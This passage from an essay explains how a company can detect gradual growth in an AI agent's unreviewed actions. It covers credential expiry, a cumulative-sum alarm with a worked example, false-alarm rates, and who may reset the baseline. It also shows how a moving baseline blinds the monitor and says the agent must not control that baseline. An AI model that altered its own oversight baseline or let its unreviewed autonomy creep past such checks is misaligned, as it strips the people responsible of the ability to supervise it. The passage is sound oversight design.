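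Expiry dates on credentials would reduce the need for audits. If the colleague's login stops working after 30 days, somebody has to decide again whether the agent should have it. But people can renew credentials with as little thought as they give to approving prompts, so the renewal form should show what the agent has used the credential for.

### A cumulative-sum alarm

Once the company has weekly figures, it needs a rule for when to investigate. Creep produces a series of small increases, so a rule based on sudden jumps can miss it. A cumulative-sum alarm, a standard method in industrial quality control, adds up increases that would each look harmless alone.

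Suppose the company has freed only tags, which make up about 20% of the support agent's edits, so its baseline for unreviewed edits is 20%. Each week it calculates

S = max(0, previous S + x − 20 − 1)

where *x* is that week's unreviewed share in percent. The 20 is the baseline, and the 1 is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a few quiet weeks don't build up credit that would hide a later rise. The company investigates when S exceeds 5.

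| Week | Unreviewed share (*x*) | Change from previous week | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | +1 point | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | +1 point | 1 |
| 3 | 23% | +1 point | 3 |
| 4 | 24% | +1 point | 6: alarm |

The alarm sounds in week four, when the share is four points above the baseline. A rule that looks for weekly jumps of five points would never fire, even if the share kept rising by a point a week and reached 72% after a year. This pace is realistic, since the share of Claude Code users with allow rules was also growing by about a point a week.

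Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out. If successive shares are 22%, 19%, 23% and 20%, S is 1, 0, 2 and 1, and nobody has to investigate. Because of the allowance, a share that rises to 21% and stays there never triggers the alarm. The company accepts that small loss of sensitivity in return for fewer false alarms.

The method works only if the baseline stays fixed. Suppose a well-meaning employee resets it every week to the previous week's share. In week four, the calculation compares 24% with 23%, subtracts the allowance of 1 and gets zero. The result is the same every other week, so S never rises, however far the share has climbed. In Vaughan's account, NASA's standard moved in this way, as engineers judged each flight partly by the damage they had accepted before.

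False alarms take time to investigate, and after several of them employees may stop taking alarms seriously, just as they stop reading approval prompts. The risk of false alarms is greatest when the agent takes few actions of a given class. Random variation moves the share by about 0.6 points in a typical week with 5,000 edits, but by almost six points with only 50, which would set off a false alarm about every six weeks. Raising the threshold from 5 to 20 would reduce that to about once every nine months. The steady rise in the example would then set off the alarm in week seven instead of week four, a small delay for reversible edits.

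If employees are supposed to make every permanent deletion themselves, the first one the agent makes is reason enough to investigate, without any such calculation.

### Who may reset the baseline

An alarm shows that the agent's freedom has grown, not that it has too much. The employee who investigates looks for the cause, which might be a new allow rule, an update or a busy week with an unusual number of tags. If the growth came from a rule that nobody can justify, the company removes the rule and keeps the baseline. If the company decides that the agent should make more edits alone, it records the decision, the evidence for it and how to reverse it. It then sets a new baseline so that the alarm doesn't keep sounding for growth it has already approved.

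The agent must not be able to change the baseline. The employees who review its work shouldn't be able to either, because a higher baseline means they get fewer prompts and fewer questions about why they stopped checking. The supplier shouldn't reset it, even though its updates may have caused the alarm. Whoever would be responsible for the damage from a mistake should reset it. In a small company, that may be the owner, after hearing from an employee who knows the work.

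Large AI developers face the same conflict of interest on a bigger scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do on the company's systems. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

Even justified resets can add up to creep. Suppose the company raises the baseline by five points five times, each time with good evidence. The share of edits the agent makes without review has then grown from 20% to 45%, but nobody has asked whether 45% is acceptable. Each reset request should therefore show the first baseline and every change since, so that the owner has to approve the whole increase, not just the latest five points.
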